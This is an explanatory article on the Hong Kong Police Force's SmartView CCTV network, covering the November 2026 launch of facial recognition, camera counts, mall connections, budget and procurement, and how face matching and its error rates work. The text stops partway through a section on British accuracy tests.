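# Facial recognition on Hong Kong's police camera network, SmartView

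## What changed on 16 November 2026?

On Monday 16 November 2026, the Hong Kong Police Force switched on facial recognition in SmartView (銳眼計劃, roughly "sharp-eye scheme"), the network of closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras it has been building in the city's public places since 2024. The software compares a face in an image with stored faces and scores how alike they are. Until then, except in tests, officers who wanted to follow a person through SmartView had to watch the footage themselves. The software can now do much of that watching, in both recorded and live footage.

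At a media briefing on 5 November, the police said that facial recognition would arrive within the month. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung of the Operations Bureau said that tracking people through CCTV by hand takes huge amounts of time and manpower. He likened the software to "thousands of eyes" at work 24 hours a day, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). Police Commissioner Joe Chow announced the start date on 14 November, after a graduation parade at the police college. Reporters asked him whether the system could recognise an offender in a mask, according to 香港文匯報's *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026), a report in the newspaper Wen Wei Po. Chow would not describe the system's technical details or limits, so as not to help people evade it. He said that the police could arrest an offender whatever the disguise, but this leaves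 unclear how well the software itself recognises covered faces.

The launch came almost a year behind the first schedule. In July 2025 the police hoped to begin by the end of that year, once the central system behind the cameras was ready, according to *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* by the public broadcaster RTHK (2025). In February 2026 Chow told a television programme that the decision depended on technical issues, the legal framework and how far the public would accept it (RTHK, 2026). On 18 October, eighteen days before the briefing, the police were still testing the function and weighing those three matters, according to Zhou (周, 2026), in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别*, an article for the mainland Chinese news site Guancha.

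### The network

The Hong Kong Police Force's information page, *SmartView*, describes the programme as a government-led initiative to install CCTV in public places with high crime rates and heavy pedestrian flow. The police run it with other government departments, under a task force on district governance chaired by the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration. Its stated purposes are to safeguard national security, prevent and detect crime, and preserve public order and safety.

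The cameras are mounted on ordinary lampposts, "smart" lampposts, government premises and police vehicles. Each equipped vehicle has two on its roof, one at the front left and one at the rear right. The Standard reported from a press conference in July 2025 that these vehicle cameras cannot zoom, tilt or turn. The police then had about 60 such vehicles and planned to have 200 by the end of the year.

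SmartView also takes in connected cameras, which belong to other bodies, such as government departments, railways and shopping malls, and feed their pictures into the police system. Without these connections, an investigator who wants footage from several owners has to contact each of them, view the recordings and piece together the route of a person or car. Connecting the cameras makes this faster because the officer can search from one place. The Security Bureau and the police gave this reason in a February 2026 paper for the Legislative Council, *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), and proposed connecting more cameras in tunnels, the common areas of public housing estates, sports venues, the airport and the boundary crossings.

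Zhou wrote that by October the police had connected cameras belonging to the airport, the railway and public housing estates. Malls are next, and Wen Wei Po reported that by mid-November four had agreed to join.

Before November, some of SmartView's software could already estimate crowd sizes and read number plates, so officers could have the system flag a vehicle they were looking for. In the Legislative Council paper, the government said it wanted more such functions, including "early identification" of wanted people and people involved in serious crime. The words "facial recognition" do not appear in the paper, although the government used it to ask legislators to support funding for the analysis software. Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, had been more explicit the year before, when he told legislators that the AI functions would "naturally" apply to people as well, for example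 to follow a suspect, according to Agence France-Presse's story on the launch, carried by Noovo Info as *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026).

### Recorded footage and live pictures

Most public information about the new function comes from officers talking to reporters. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of 19 sources that the anoni.net community published a week before the launch, found no government press release on the 5 November briefing. The accounts it collected describe two uses.

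A retrospective search looks through recorded footage or stored face data for one person. An officer enters a suspect's facial features and chooses which clips, cameras or hours to search. The software then picks out where that person seems to appear.

A live alert is an automatic warning when someone the police are looking for passes a camera. The police gave the example of a missing elderly person at high risk. The family supplies a recent photograph and agrees to its use, and the system alerts officers as soon as the face appears on camera. The people whose faces a live system searches for make up its watchlist. The police usually give the example of missing people, but suspects can go on the list too. RTHK reported that an officer described the same kind of alert for both in July 2025.

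A retrospective search can show where someone has been, while a live alert gives officers a person's position in time to stop them. Zhou thought that combining live connection with face matching could change the nature of the system far more than adding a few thousand cameras would. Zhou added that Hong Kong could not yet be said to have a real-time face-tracking network. A month later the police had the tool for one, though on an unknown share of their cameras.

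Reports of the briefing disagree about whether the software runs all the time. Hong Kong Free Press reported a senior superintendent as saying that it would not operate round the clock and that each use would need approval from an inspector or higher. Two other outlets reported the same officer as saying that the system could run 24 hours a day. These accounts could both be right if, as the anoni.net community infers, the police do not routinely match faces across all cameras but can run the matching continuously once an officer has approval for a particular search. Another officer's remarks at the briefing support this inference. The officer, a superintendent, said that computing power is limited, so the police will not activate facial recognition on every camera but will direct capacity to chosen cameras, round the clock if necessary.

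### How many cameras?

Reports of the launch differ on the network's size. Agence France-Presse wrote that the police had installed more than 5,000 cameras since 2024. The Standard and Wen Wei Po both reported more than 10,000 installed cameras.

The two figures differ mostly in whose cameras they count. According to the Legislative Council paper, the first phase of SmartView ended in late 2025 with about 5,000 cameras installed by the police and about 6,000 connected cameras belonging to other departments and organisations. The news agency's figure fits the police's own cameras. The total, including connected cameras, is about 11,000, which fits "more than 10,000", although "installed" is the wrong word for the connected cameras, which make up over half of the total.

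The larger figure is more likely to be the sum of the two kinds of camera than a count of the police's own. The Standard's report of the briefing attaches it to the completed first phase, which produced 5,000 cameras of one kind and 6,000 of the other. The Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報) still gave those two numbers separately when it reported Chow's announcement in *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). The other reading is possible because, according to The Standard, the police planned in July 2025 to install 5,000 cameras by the end of that year, another 5,000 in 2026 and 15,000 altogether by 2027. If they had kept to that plan, they would have had close to 10,000 cameras of their own by November 2026.

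It also means that the figures quoted at the launch were almost a year old. The government had planned to start the second phase in April 2026 and add more than 20,000 cameras a year, to reach about 60,000 in 2028. Unless that phase stalled, the network had more than 11,000 cameras in November, but the launch reports do not give the actual number.

Neither total is the number of cameras that can match faces. At the July 2025 press conference, the police said that some SmartView cameras already had facial recognition built in, but that it would stay inactive until the central system was ready. Whether a camera was suitable depended on its height and the lighting, since a camera high on a post captures much of the top of a person's head, and deep shadow leaves software little facial detail to compare. The Standard reported that Leung did not disclose how many cameras qualified.

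Sixteen months later, on 5 November, the superintendent attributed the limit to processing capacity rather than to the cameras. The police can move that capacity from one camera to another. According to the anoni.net community, citing the trade publication ID Tech, a superintendent also said that the police could activate the function on connected cameras as well as their own. If so, the central computers can probably match faces from cameras that have no face software, and the July 2025 category of specially equipped cameras matters less than it did. Camera height and lighting would still matter, because the computers can't recover a face that the camera didn't capture.

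Agence France-Presse reported that Hong Kong had deployed facial recognition across its entire camera network, and Wen Wei Po reported in a headline that more than 10,000 cameras were being upgraded. Both reports are defensible if they mean that an officer could, with approval, use the function on a great many cameras, but they mislead if a reader pictures 10,000 cameras checking faces at once, which the police have said they lack the computing power to do. All 60,000 cameras are expected to be able to use the function by 2028, according to Chan (陳, 2026) in *警「銳眼計劃」閉路電視本月加入人臉識別功能*, on the news site Metro HK, but this too describes what the police could switch on.

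### Who comes into view

The police are looking for few people, but to find one of them in an afternoon's footage from a station entrance, the software has to examine the face of everyone who went through that afternoon. The function therefore affects anyone who passes a camera the police have chosen for a search, whether or not they are connected with the case.

The anoni.net community pointed out that tourists and business travellers, like residents, may have their images sent to the police when they walk through a connected mall. The airport and the railway are already on the network, so many visitors will pass connected cameras before they reach a mall.

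People cannot always tell which cameras belong to SmartView. The Hong Kong Police Force promises to put up conspicuous notices near the cameras it installs, but says notices near connected cameras are at the property owner's discretion. Chris Tang said on 18 October that the government was still discussing whether to tell shoppers that a mall's cameras feed the police system, and that telling them might not be necessary, Zhou reported. He also said that the police might need live pictures from crime black spots, and that whether a connection ran 24 hours a day would depend on the circumstances.

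### The first days

On 18 November, the police confirmed to the Global Times, a mainland Chinese state newspaper, that they had activated facial recognition two days earlier. They said it would serve only as an investigative tool (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). Officers would review whatever the system flagged and use other methods of investigation before deciding what to do. The police added finding children lost in large crowds to the uses they had described at the briefing. They also said that only a small number of trained officers would have access, and that they would keep face data for no more than 180 days. They still planned to connect the malls later in the year.

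Zhao's report of the statement mentions no arrests, rescues or number of searches from the first two days. SmartView's totals of nearly 2,200 solved cases and more than 2,800 arrests run to 31 October, Wen Wei Po noted, so they cover the period before the launch, when facial recognition had been used only in trials. Some launch coverage presented these totals alongside the new function, which could make them look like results of facial recognition.

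## How did a trial of 15 cameras become a plan for 60,000?

The first target was 2,000 cameras. In early 2024 Warner Cheuk, the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration, said that 600 would be in place by mid-year and the other 1,400 by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *2000 cams to join anti crime drive*. They would go to busy places and places the police considered high-risk, and the police could move them later.

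The police wanted to run a technical trial first. In February 2024 the Security Bureau told legislators that the police had picked 615 locations and would begin the next month with 15 sets of cameras in Mong Kok, a crowded commercial district in Kowloon, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong police to install 15 sets of CCTV cameras* (2024). The trial seems to have started slightly late. In a paper dated 19 April, eight district council members wrote that the police had installed the sets "this month", and the government also dates the start of SmartView to April 2024. The sites included the areas around two shopping centres, Sin Tat Plaza and Langham Place. Each set carried a QR code that passers-by could scan for details of the scheme, but the council members asked for more conspicuous signs, partly because a visible warning might deter criminals.

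By December 2024 the police had installed 612 sets, less than a third of the year's target. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung now said that they would install the first 2,000 by the end of 2025 and then add up to 2,500 a year, to reach about 7,000 in 2027, as Wong reported in *Hong Kong police to put up 6,400 more surveillance cameras*.

Installation was much faster the next year. Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by the Sarawak Tribune, reported almost 4,000 cameras around October 2025, and there were about 5,000 when the first phase ended at the end of the year.

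Some of this growth may come from a change in what the police counted. In 2024 they often counted "sets" (組, which also means "group"), and later they counted cameras. If a set holds two or three cameras, the 2,000 sets planned for the end of 2025 would be roughly the same as the 5,000 cameras in place by then. But officials and reporters used the two words loosely, and it is not clear how many cameras are in a set, so the police may instead have sped up the rollout.

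### Where the 60,000 comes from

In July 2025 the police still planned to have 15,000 cameras by 2027. That September, Chief Executive John Lee used his Policy Address, the government's yearly statement of its plans, to raise the figure to about 60,000 in 2028.

| Announced | Target | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2,000 by the end of 2024 | Police cameras |
| December 2024 | 2,000 by the end of 2025, about 7,000 in 2027 | Sets of police cameras |
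| July 2025 | 5,000 by the end of 2025, 15,000 by 2027 | Police cameras |
| September 2025 | About 60,000 in 2028 | Police and connected cameras |
| February 2026 | About 6,500 more between 2028 and 2031 | Not broken down |

The September figure of 60,000 cameras was four times the July figure of 15,000, but it counts more kinds of camera. The July figure covered only cameras that the police would install themselves. The September figure and the yearly addition of more than 20,000 also include connected cameras, according to a Hong Kong Free Press report excerpted in Information for Practice's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year* (2026). News reports that 60,000 cameras will be "installed" are therefore misleading.

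The government's funding papers do not divide the total between new and connected cameras. In February 2026, Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, told legislators that the cameras would cost roughly HK$1,000 each and account for about 1 percent of the HK$4 billion cost, according to RTHK's *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system* (2026). Those figures imply that the police would buy about 40,000 cameras. The network is due to grow by about 55,000 between the end of 2025 and 2031, which would leave some 15,000 to connect. Tang was rounding, so the real split could be quite different, but his figures suggest that the police mean to buy tens of thousands of cameras as well as connect other people's.

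The first phase concentrated on crime black spots. In the second and third, the government wants to cover major roads, critical infrastructure, the approaches to MTR (railway) stations, Light Rail platforms and public transport interchanges, according to its February paper for the Legislative Council. It also wants more connected cameras in places such as tunnels, housing estates and the airport.

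The police were already discussing these connections in July 2025 with the MTR Corporation and the government departments for transport, housing and leisure. Leung hoped to finish in two to three years, RTHK reported. The work is slow because the systems have different specifications, and some need upgrades or extra equipment before they can send pictures to the police.

The second phase is due to end in March 2028. The third, which runs to March 2031, is meant for newly developed communities and would bring the total to about 66,500 cameras. The network may grow beyond that. The Standard quotes Police Commissioner Joe Chow as saying "the more cameras, the better," and in February 2026 he said that 60,000 was only an initial stage and that officials would consider expanding further.

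### When facial recognition entered the plan

Officials talked about facial recognition from the beginning, though more openly in interviews than in the papers they gave legislators. The February 2024 paper on the Mong Kok trial did not mention it, as Hong Kong Free Press noted in its headline. According to The Standard, Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, said on a radio programme at about the same time that he would not rule out facial recognition.

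By July 2024 Tang had gone further, telling the South China Morning Post that the police cameras would have facial recognition. He called this "a natural trend", as Ma reported in *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*. The police then had only the 15 trial sets, so almost every SmartView camera has gone up since the government announced that it intended to use them for face matching.

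The timing was much less settled. In July 2025 the police hoped to start using facial recognition by the end of the year, and Leung said that many of the new cameras already had the function. In October the legislator Benson Luk asked whether the growing network would include it. Tang said that the present system did not have facial recognition and that the police were still studying which technology to use, what resources it needed and what to do first, according to The Standard. Leung may have been talking about the cameras and Tang about the central system behind them. Tang gave no date, and the year ended without a launch.

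Chow's statements in February 2026 were not quite consistent either. On 14 February he said the police had no concrete timetable for their planned set of AI video tools because they first had to resolve legal and infrastructure issues, according to RTHK's *More CCTV 'puts police streets ahead in crime fight'* (2026). The next day he said he hoped to have facial recognition in 2026 or 2027. He also argued that the public had changed its mind, saying in an interview covered by RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026) that society had broadly opposed the cameras twenty or thirty years earlier.

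Neither report explains what the legal issues were. The infrastructure problem is easier to understand because the police did not yet have the money for the larger system. The March vote to fund it probably removed one obstacle. Chow had promised to tell the public before facial recognition went live, and he did so at the November briefing, eleven days before the launch.

### The malls

Leung said in July 2025 that private property would come after the government departments and the railway. The police would study whether they could add cameras that film public places in malls, industrial buildings and commercial towers. By February 2026 Chow expected several malls to join within the year. He said that joining was not mandatory for all malls and that the police were looking for crowded or "strategic" ones. RTHK reported that he was interested in the people passing by, not necessarily in what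 happened inside. He added that some malls might not be useful at first and that the police could connect them later if needed.

On 18 October 2026 Tang said that the talks had reached their final stage, according to Zhou. Two days later the news outlet The Collective HK contacted the owners of 16 malls to ask if they planned to join and if they would put up extra signs to tell shoppers. Two groups replied that they had no further information, and several others did not reply, according to the anoni.net community. Sino Group, a property developer, was among those that did not reply. Less than three weeks later the press named two of its malls among the first four to agree.

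Those two are Olympian City and Tuen Mun Town Plaza. The others are Kwai Chung Shopping Centre, owned by the Hong Kong Housing Authority, and Sierra Life in Fanling, owned by the Hong Kong Housing Society, according to *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視* by 森焱 (2026) on the technology site unwire.hk. Both owners are public housing bodies, so the first "private" malls include only one commercial owner. This short list is weak evidence that commercial landlords are keen, although the police called the response from malls very positive.

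The police aimed to connect the first malls by the end of 2026. When the anoni.net community checked on 8 November, the police had not announced any connections. On 18 November, they told the Global Times that they still planned to connect malls later in the year. There is no sign that any mall had joined by then.

Once a mall is connected, officers will no longer have to go there and fill out paperwork to get its footage, according to the anoni.net community.

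#### Notices for shoppers

The police put up notices where their own cameras film. According to their leaflet on the scheme, they do so on the recommendation of the Privacy Commissioner, the regulator for personal data. Tang told legislators in February 2026 that notices would appear in any area where cameras were installed. But this assurance did not cover connected cameras, whose owners decide whether to mention SmartView.

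According to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest, the police said at the November briefing that they did not need to require a SmartView notice under every camera because malls already display notices about their CCTV. They reached this decision after consulting the Department of Justice and the Privacy Commissioner. The police will encourage malls to add SmartView signs but will not enforce this, 森焱 wrote, citing the broadcaster Now News.

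The first reason is not very convincing. A shopper who reads an ordinary mall notice learns that there is a camera, but not that the police can watch through it or search its pictures for a face. The shopper will probably assume that the mall's security staff watch it. The exception is also large, because connected cameras already made up more than half of the network at the end of 2025.

### What it costs

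The second and third phases will cost HK$4.07 billion (about US$520 million) in one-off spending over the financial years 2026–27 to 2031–32. The Security Bureau and the police broke this down in their March 2026 paper for the Legislative Council's Finance Committee, which decides on public spending.

| Item | HK$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre connections | 1,311 | 32% |
| Design, installation and other services | 956 | 24% |
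| Hardware, including cameras, servers and storage | 893 | 22% |
| Software | 353 | 9% |
| Contract staff | 216 | 5% |
| Contingency | 203 | 5% |
| Supervision, testing, security and privacy assessments | 91 | 2% |
| Site preparation | 42 | 1% |
| Training for police officers | 1 | under 0.1% |

The largest budget item is the fibre that carries the pictures. Leung said in November that SmartView uses a dedicated fibre network and that the risk of hackers stealing data from it was quite low. Facial recognition has no separate budget line, so the public cannot see what it costs. The money for it is presumably in the budgets for software, servers and services.

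The government expects the whole system to be in full operation in March 2031, yet it has budgeted HK$1.12 billion, more than a quarter of the one-off funding, for the financial year that starts the following month. About half of that is for services such as system design and installation. The paper does not explain why so much of this spending comes after the work is due to be finished.

Running costs start at HK$73 million in 2026–27 and rise to HK$243 million a year from 2036–37. The growing number of cameras, which the government gives as the reason, can explain only part of this increase. Costs reach about HK$130 million a year in the early 2030s, by which time all the planned cameras should be in place, and then nearly double in 2036–37. Most of that jump is for hardware repair and maintenance, so ageing equipment is a more likely cause.

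These figures leave out the police's own staff. With staff included, the government estimates a total cost of HK$5.69 billion over the eleven years to 2036–37, before subtracting the modest savings the police expect from spending less time on footage.

### The vote and the supplier

Tang defended the budget before the Legislative Council's security panel on 24 February. He called it "hyper-compressed" and told members the figure was final, with no room for reductions, according to The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion*. RTHK reported that he also gave facial recognition as an example of how the expanded system could help track criminals' movements. Legislators who followed the discussion therefore knew of this use, even though neither funding paper mentions it.

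The panel supported the request, and the Finance Committee approved it on 27 March. Lawmakers asked about recurrent staff costs of about HK$26 million a year and whether the AI software might soon be out of date, according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026). The government replied that the system's value should not be "purely measured in monetary terms" and stressed its ability to prevent crime. This reply, as reported, does not answer the question about the software. But the budget includes money for software maintenance and, from 2032–33, for contract staff who would improve the system "when necessary", so the government has planned for some updating.

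The police also proposed to choose suppliers by "direct engagement", approaching companies themselves instead of inviting open bids. They argued in the Finance Committee paper that SmartView bears directly on national security and public safety, and that a geopolitical risk assessment had pointed to medium- and long-term risks to the supply chain and information security. They also wanted the new equipment to work smoothly with the first phase. Tang told the panel that geopolitics must not affect the supply of the equipment.

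A police force has reason to worry about a supplier that might be cut off by sanctions or might leave a backdoor in the system. But direct engagement leaves no rival bids to compare the price against, so Tang's claim that the budget had no slack is hard to check. Seeking a smooth fit with the first phase also favours whichever companies built it.

The government planned to award the contract in April 2026. Neither funding paper names a supplier, and it is not clear who won the contract or whether the government awarded it on time. Without knowing which company makes the face-matching software, outsiders cannot look up how well its products have done in independent tests.

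## How does the system find a face?

The police have not published SmartView's technical design, but almost all modern facial recognition follows the same basic steps, so SmartView's software probably does too.

### From a picture to a score

Video is a series of still images called frames. The software first scans a frame for anything shaped like a face and marks where each one is. This step, called detection, does not identify whose face it is. A frame from a busy street can contain dozens of faces.

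The software then aligns each face. It locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, resizes and crops the picture to put these landmarks in standard positions. This produces a small square image, often 112 pixels on each side.

A neural network turns this image into a face template, typically a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on millions of photographs labelled by person. They adjust it until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person, even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed, and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. No single number stands for the width of the nose or anything else a person would recognise. The numbers are useful only for comparison with other templates from the same network.

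The usual way to compare two templates, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². If each template is an arrow, the formula measures how close two arrows are to pointing the same way. A score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means the two faces have little in common.

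Suppose templates had three numbers instead of 512, and a wanted man's template was (3, 1, 2), which has a length of about 3.74. Three people walk past a camera, and each of their templates has a length of 3.

| Passer-by | Template | Sum of products | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 2) | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 | 11 ÷ (3.74 × 3) = 0.98 |
| B | (1, 2, 2) | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 9 ÷ (3.74 × 3) = 0.80 |
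| C | (2, −2, 1) | 6 − 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 ÷ (3.74 × 3) = 0.53 |

The software reports any face that scores above a threshold set by its operator or maker. With a threshold of 0.9 it would report only A, and with 0.75 it would report A and B. Neither score proves who the person is. A could be a stranger who looks like the wanted man, and B could be the wanted man filmed from a bad angle. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police want but also produces more false matches.

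### What a search needs and what an alert needs

The simplest way to run a retrospective search is to start from the recording. If the officer picks 20 cameras and three hours, the software has to search 60 hours of video. Even at only five frames a second, it has to check about a million frames. It has to detect, align and convert the faces in all of them before it can compare any with the suspect's.

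A system can instead compute templates as the footage comes in and keep them as an index. A later search then only has to compare templates, which is very fast. The index is also small. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so a million of them take up about two gigabytes, while one camera sending video at four megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day.

It is not clear whether SmartView builds an index of faces in advance or searches recordings when officers request it. An index would hold the templates of passers-by whom nobody was looking for at the time. If the software works from recordings instead, it needs to keep only the results of searches that officers have made.

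The evidence comes from press accounts, collected by the anoni.net community, of why the police keep face data for longer than footage. In one account, the police said that feature data takes up very little space and that some crimes may have happened six months or a year earlier. This suggests that the system keeps an index of faces, because it could only trace where someone went four months ago, before anyone suspected them, if it had stored something about their face at the time. Other accounts describe the data as records of times and places, which could just be a log of past matches, and according to one, the data includes photographs of faces. The first explanation is the most specific, but it does not prove that the system keeps an index.

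A live alert needs a watchlist of templates prepared in advance. The software has to convert each face into a template within moments of it appearing and compare it with every entry on the list. It needs to store only the watchlist and a record of the alerts, and it can delete everyone else's template immediately. The police have not said whether SmartView does this.

The two uses also need different thresholds. After a robbery, a detective can look through fifty possible matches and discard most of them. A live alert may send officers to stop someone within minutes, so a sensible operator would set a higher threshold for live alerts. It is not known whether the police do this.

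The police have described two cases from their tests. In October 2026, they entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who had left a care home, and found the person within about an hour and a half of the report. 森焱 adds that the person had dementia. In the other case, the software used a robbery suspect's facial features to detect where the suspect appeared after the crime, and the police made an arrest. The cases show that the software can help under real conditions. But the police chose which cases to describe, and without the number of failed searches, the cases are weak evidence of how often it works.

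In both cases the police had an image of a person's face and used it to look for the person's location. They did not need a name, and a still from a shop's camera could be enough. The same technology can also identify an unknown person by comparing their face with a collection of named photographs, but the uses the police announced in November do not include this.

### In the camera or on central servers

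Software can process faces in the camera or on central servers. A camera with a suitable chip can detect faces and compute their templates itself, so it needs to send only small amounts of data. Each new camera also adds a processor, so capacity grows with the network. But the chips are weaker than a server's, and the operator has to keep the software updated on thousands of devices.

With central processing, the cameras send video to servers, which do all the facial recognition. This needs fast connections and a lot of computing power in one place, but it works with ordinary cameras. It also avoids a compatibility problem, because templates from different neural networks cannot be compared. If a mall's cameras computed templates with their maker's software, the police could not match them against a watchlist made with another product and would need the pictures instead.

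SmartView may process faces both in its cameras and on a central system, since the police said in 2025 that some of the cameras had built-in face software. Even a camera that computes its own templates needs a central system to send it a watchlist or to compare its templates against one.

Most of the later evidence suggests that the analysis runs on the servers rather than in the cameras. The government told the Legislative Council in February 2026 that SmartView's video management system, which dates from 2024, needed more capacity and better processors to handle the extra footage. It also planned an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox" to analyse that footage. By the Secretary for Security's figures, cameras account for only about HK$40 million of the hardware budget, leaving roughly HK$850 million for servers, storage and network equipment. At about HK$1,000 each, the cameras are probably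 fairly basic.

Central processing would explain why the police say they lack the computing power to match faces on every camera at once. At five frames a second each, 11,000 cameras produce 55,000 frames every second, and 60,000 cameras would produce 300,000. The servers would have to scan each frame for faces and then run the neural network on each face found, which takes billions of calculations per face.

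Checking one face against a watchlist of 1,000 people takes about half a million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work of computing the face's template. So limited computing power restricts how many cameras the police can use for face matching at once, but hardly restricts how many people they can look for. The police could remove this limit by buying more computing power. As chips get cheaper and software gets more efficient, they could eventually match faces on far more of their existing cameras.

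#### Does it run 24 hours a day?

Part of the confusion in the reports of the November briefing is that several different things can run all day.

When Chris Tang spoke in October about 24-hour operation, he was talking about the connection to a camera. A mall's camera could send pictures to the police all day without any software checking the faces in them.

Face matching probably runs only during an approved search and on the cameras chosen for it. For example, the system could look for a missing person's face overnight at ten stations while thousands of other cameras only record.

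Third, SmartView might compute templates between searches. If it builds an index, it must process faces from at least some cameras before anyone requests a search. The police could then truthfully say that matching does not run round the clock, even if the software converts faces into templates all day.

### What the street does to a face

Facial recognition works best on a sharp, well-lit picture of someone looking straight at the camera, as in a passport photograph, but street cameras rarely capture pictures like that.

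The first problem is that faces are small in the image. A high-definition image is 1,920 pixels wide. If it covers ten metres of pavement, a face about 16 centimetres wide is only about 30 pixels wide in the image. If the camera zooms in to cover four metres, the face is about 77 pixels wide, but the camera misses most of the street.

The camera's height makes this worse. A camera five metres up a lamppost looks down at an angle of about 34 degrees on a face that is 1.6 metres above the ground and five metres away along the pavement, so it captures a lot of forehead and hair. At ten metres the angle falls to a more useful 19 degrees, but the face is little more than half as large in the picture. This is one reason the police said in 2025 that they would decide where to use the function based on the cameras' height and lighting.

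Poor light causes blur as well as shadow, because the camera has to keep its shutter open for longer. In a twenty-fifth of a second, someone walking across the view at a normal pace moves nearly six centimetres, about a third of the width of a face. Strong light from behind can turn the face into a silhouette.

The reference photograph also affects the score. Faces change with age, so a ten-year-old picture usually scores lower than a recent one. This is probably why the police ask a missing person's family for a recent photograph. For a suspect, they may have only an old picture or a low-quality still from another camera, and then both the reference and the SmartView image are poor.

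Researchers have made software better at handling poor pictures. In *AdaFace* (2022), Kim, Jain and Liu trained a network to put less weight on images too degraded to identify anyone, so it would not learn from noise. On a standard test with faces about 20 pixels across, it ranked the right person first about 70 percent of the time. That was among the best results at the time, and newer software may do better. The same network was right more than 99 percent of the time on the easier task of judging whether two fairly clear photographs showed the same person.

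Video helps make up for this. A person who crosses a camera's view may appear in a hundred frames, and the software can use the clearest of them or combine several. The police can also choose good locations. At an escalator or a ticket gate, people pass one at a time, at a known distance and in steady light, and most face forward. Connected cameras in stations and malls may therefore be more useful for facial recognition than many of the police's own lamppost cameras.

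The software may not be able to search the whole picture for faces. In 2025 the police showed reporters footage in which the system had pixelated the outside of a private building, according to The Standard. If the system does this before the software analyses the picture, the software cannot find a face at a window there.

### Can it recognise someone in a mask?

When asked about masks before the launch, Police Commissioner Joe Chow promised arrests but did not say that the software could recognise masked faces. Wen Wei Po went a little further, crediting the police with the "ability and technology" to deal with any disguise, and Sing Tao did much the same. A reader of either paper could easily conclude that the software works on masked faces.

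The police have other ways to find a masked robber. They can follow the person from camera to camera by their clothes, read the number plate of the getaway car, or look for a moment when the mask comes off. Facial recognition can help with the last of these, because someone who covers their face for a robbery may uncover it at a railway station half an hour later. This may have happened in the robbery case from the tests, in which the software found where the suspect appeared after the crime, but the reports do not say whether the suspect had worn a mask.

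Software can recognise many people wearing masks, because the eyes, eyebrows and forehead carry a lot of information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known independent tests of facial recognition, measured this in 2020. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka drew digital masks on photographs of travellers and compared them with unmasked pictures of the same people. They tested 89 algorithms written before the COVID-19 pandemic. The best ones failed to match about 0.3 percent of people without masks and about 5 percent with them. Many otherwise good algorithms failed 20 to 50 percent of the time with masks. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more failures.

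Developers adapted quickly, and by the end of 2020 the best algorithms in NIST's follow-up test failed on only 2.4 to 5 percent of masked faces. So an ordinary surgical mask can't be relied on to prevent recognition, and it is probably even less effective against software from 2026.

But NIST used fairly good photographs, and the algorithms only had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. SmartView has to pick one person out of a crowd, often from a worse picture. A mask hides half of a face that may already be small and blurred. If the person adds sunglasses and a cap, the software may not detect a face at all, leaving no template to compare. It is very unlikely that any system can reliably recognise people in every disguise from the face alone.

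Chow's reason for keeping the system's limits secret makes sense for some details, such as which cameras can match faces or from what distance. The reason is less convincing for masks, because it is already public knowledge that covering more of the face makes recognition harder. The police could publish an overall success rate for masked faces without giving offenders much help.

### What the police have not published

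Outsiders can explain how a system like SmartView works, but not how well this one does. Several basic facts are missing.

| Not published | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Supplier and algorithm | Whether the software has been through independent tests, and with what results |
| Threshold for each use | How the police balance missed people against false matches |
| Size of the watchlist | How many people the live system looks for at once |
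| Results of the police's own tests | How often the software succeeds on Hong Kong's streets |
| Number of cameras that can match faces at once | How much of the city the police can search live |
| Whether the system stores templates of people nobody is looking for | Whether the police can trace someone's past movements after the footage is gone |

The threshold means little unless the algorithm is known. A score of 0.6 may be strong evidence of a match with one algorithm and weak evidence with another, because each algorithm distributes its scores differently.

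The police have some test results, since they tried the function before the launch, and the budget for the next two phases covers more testing. The funding papers contain no commitment to publish any of the results.

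## How often would it pick out the wrong person?

Neither the police nor any outside laboratory has published an accuracy test of SmartView. The best evidence comes from tests of other products and from British police forces, which publish results for their own live systems. This evidence is only a rough guide to Hong Kong, because error rates depend on the software, cameras and settings. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* pointed out that one accuracy figure in the debate over Essex Police's system came from a test of the wrong product. The test was of NEC's software, which the London police use, but Essex uses Corsight's.

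### Misses and false matches

Two rates measure the software's errors:

miss rate = sought people who pass without a match ÷ all sought people who pass

false match rate = other people who set off a match ÷ all other people who pass

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much a higher threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. In 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among the ordinary crowd. Most did so about ten times. The laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute, later ran the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces and estimated the false match rate for shorter lists.

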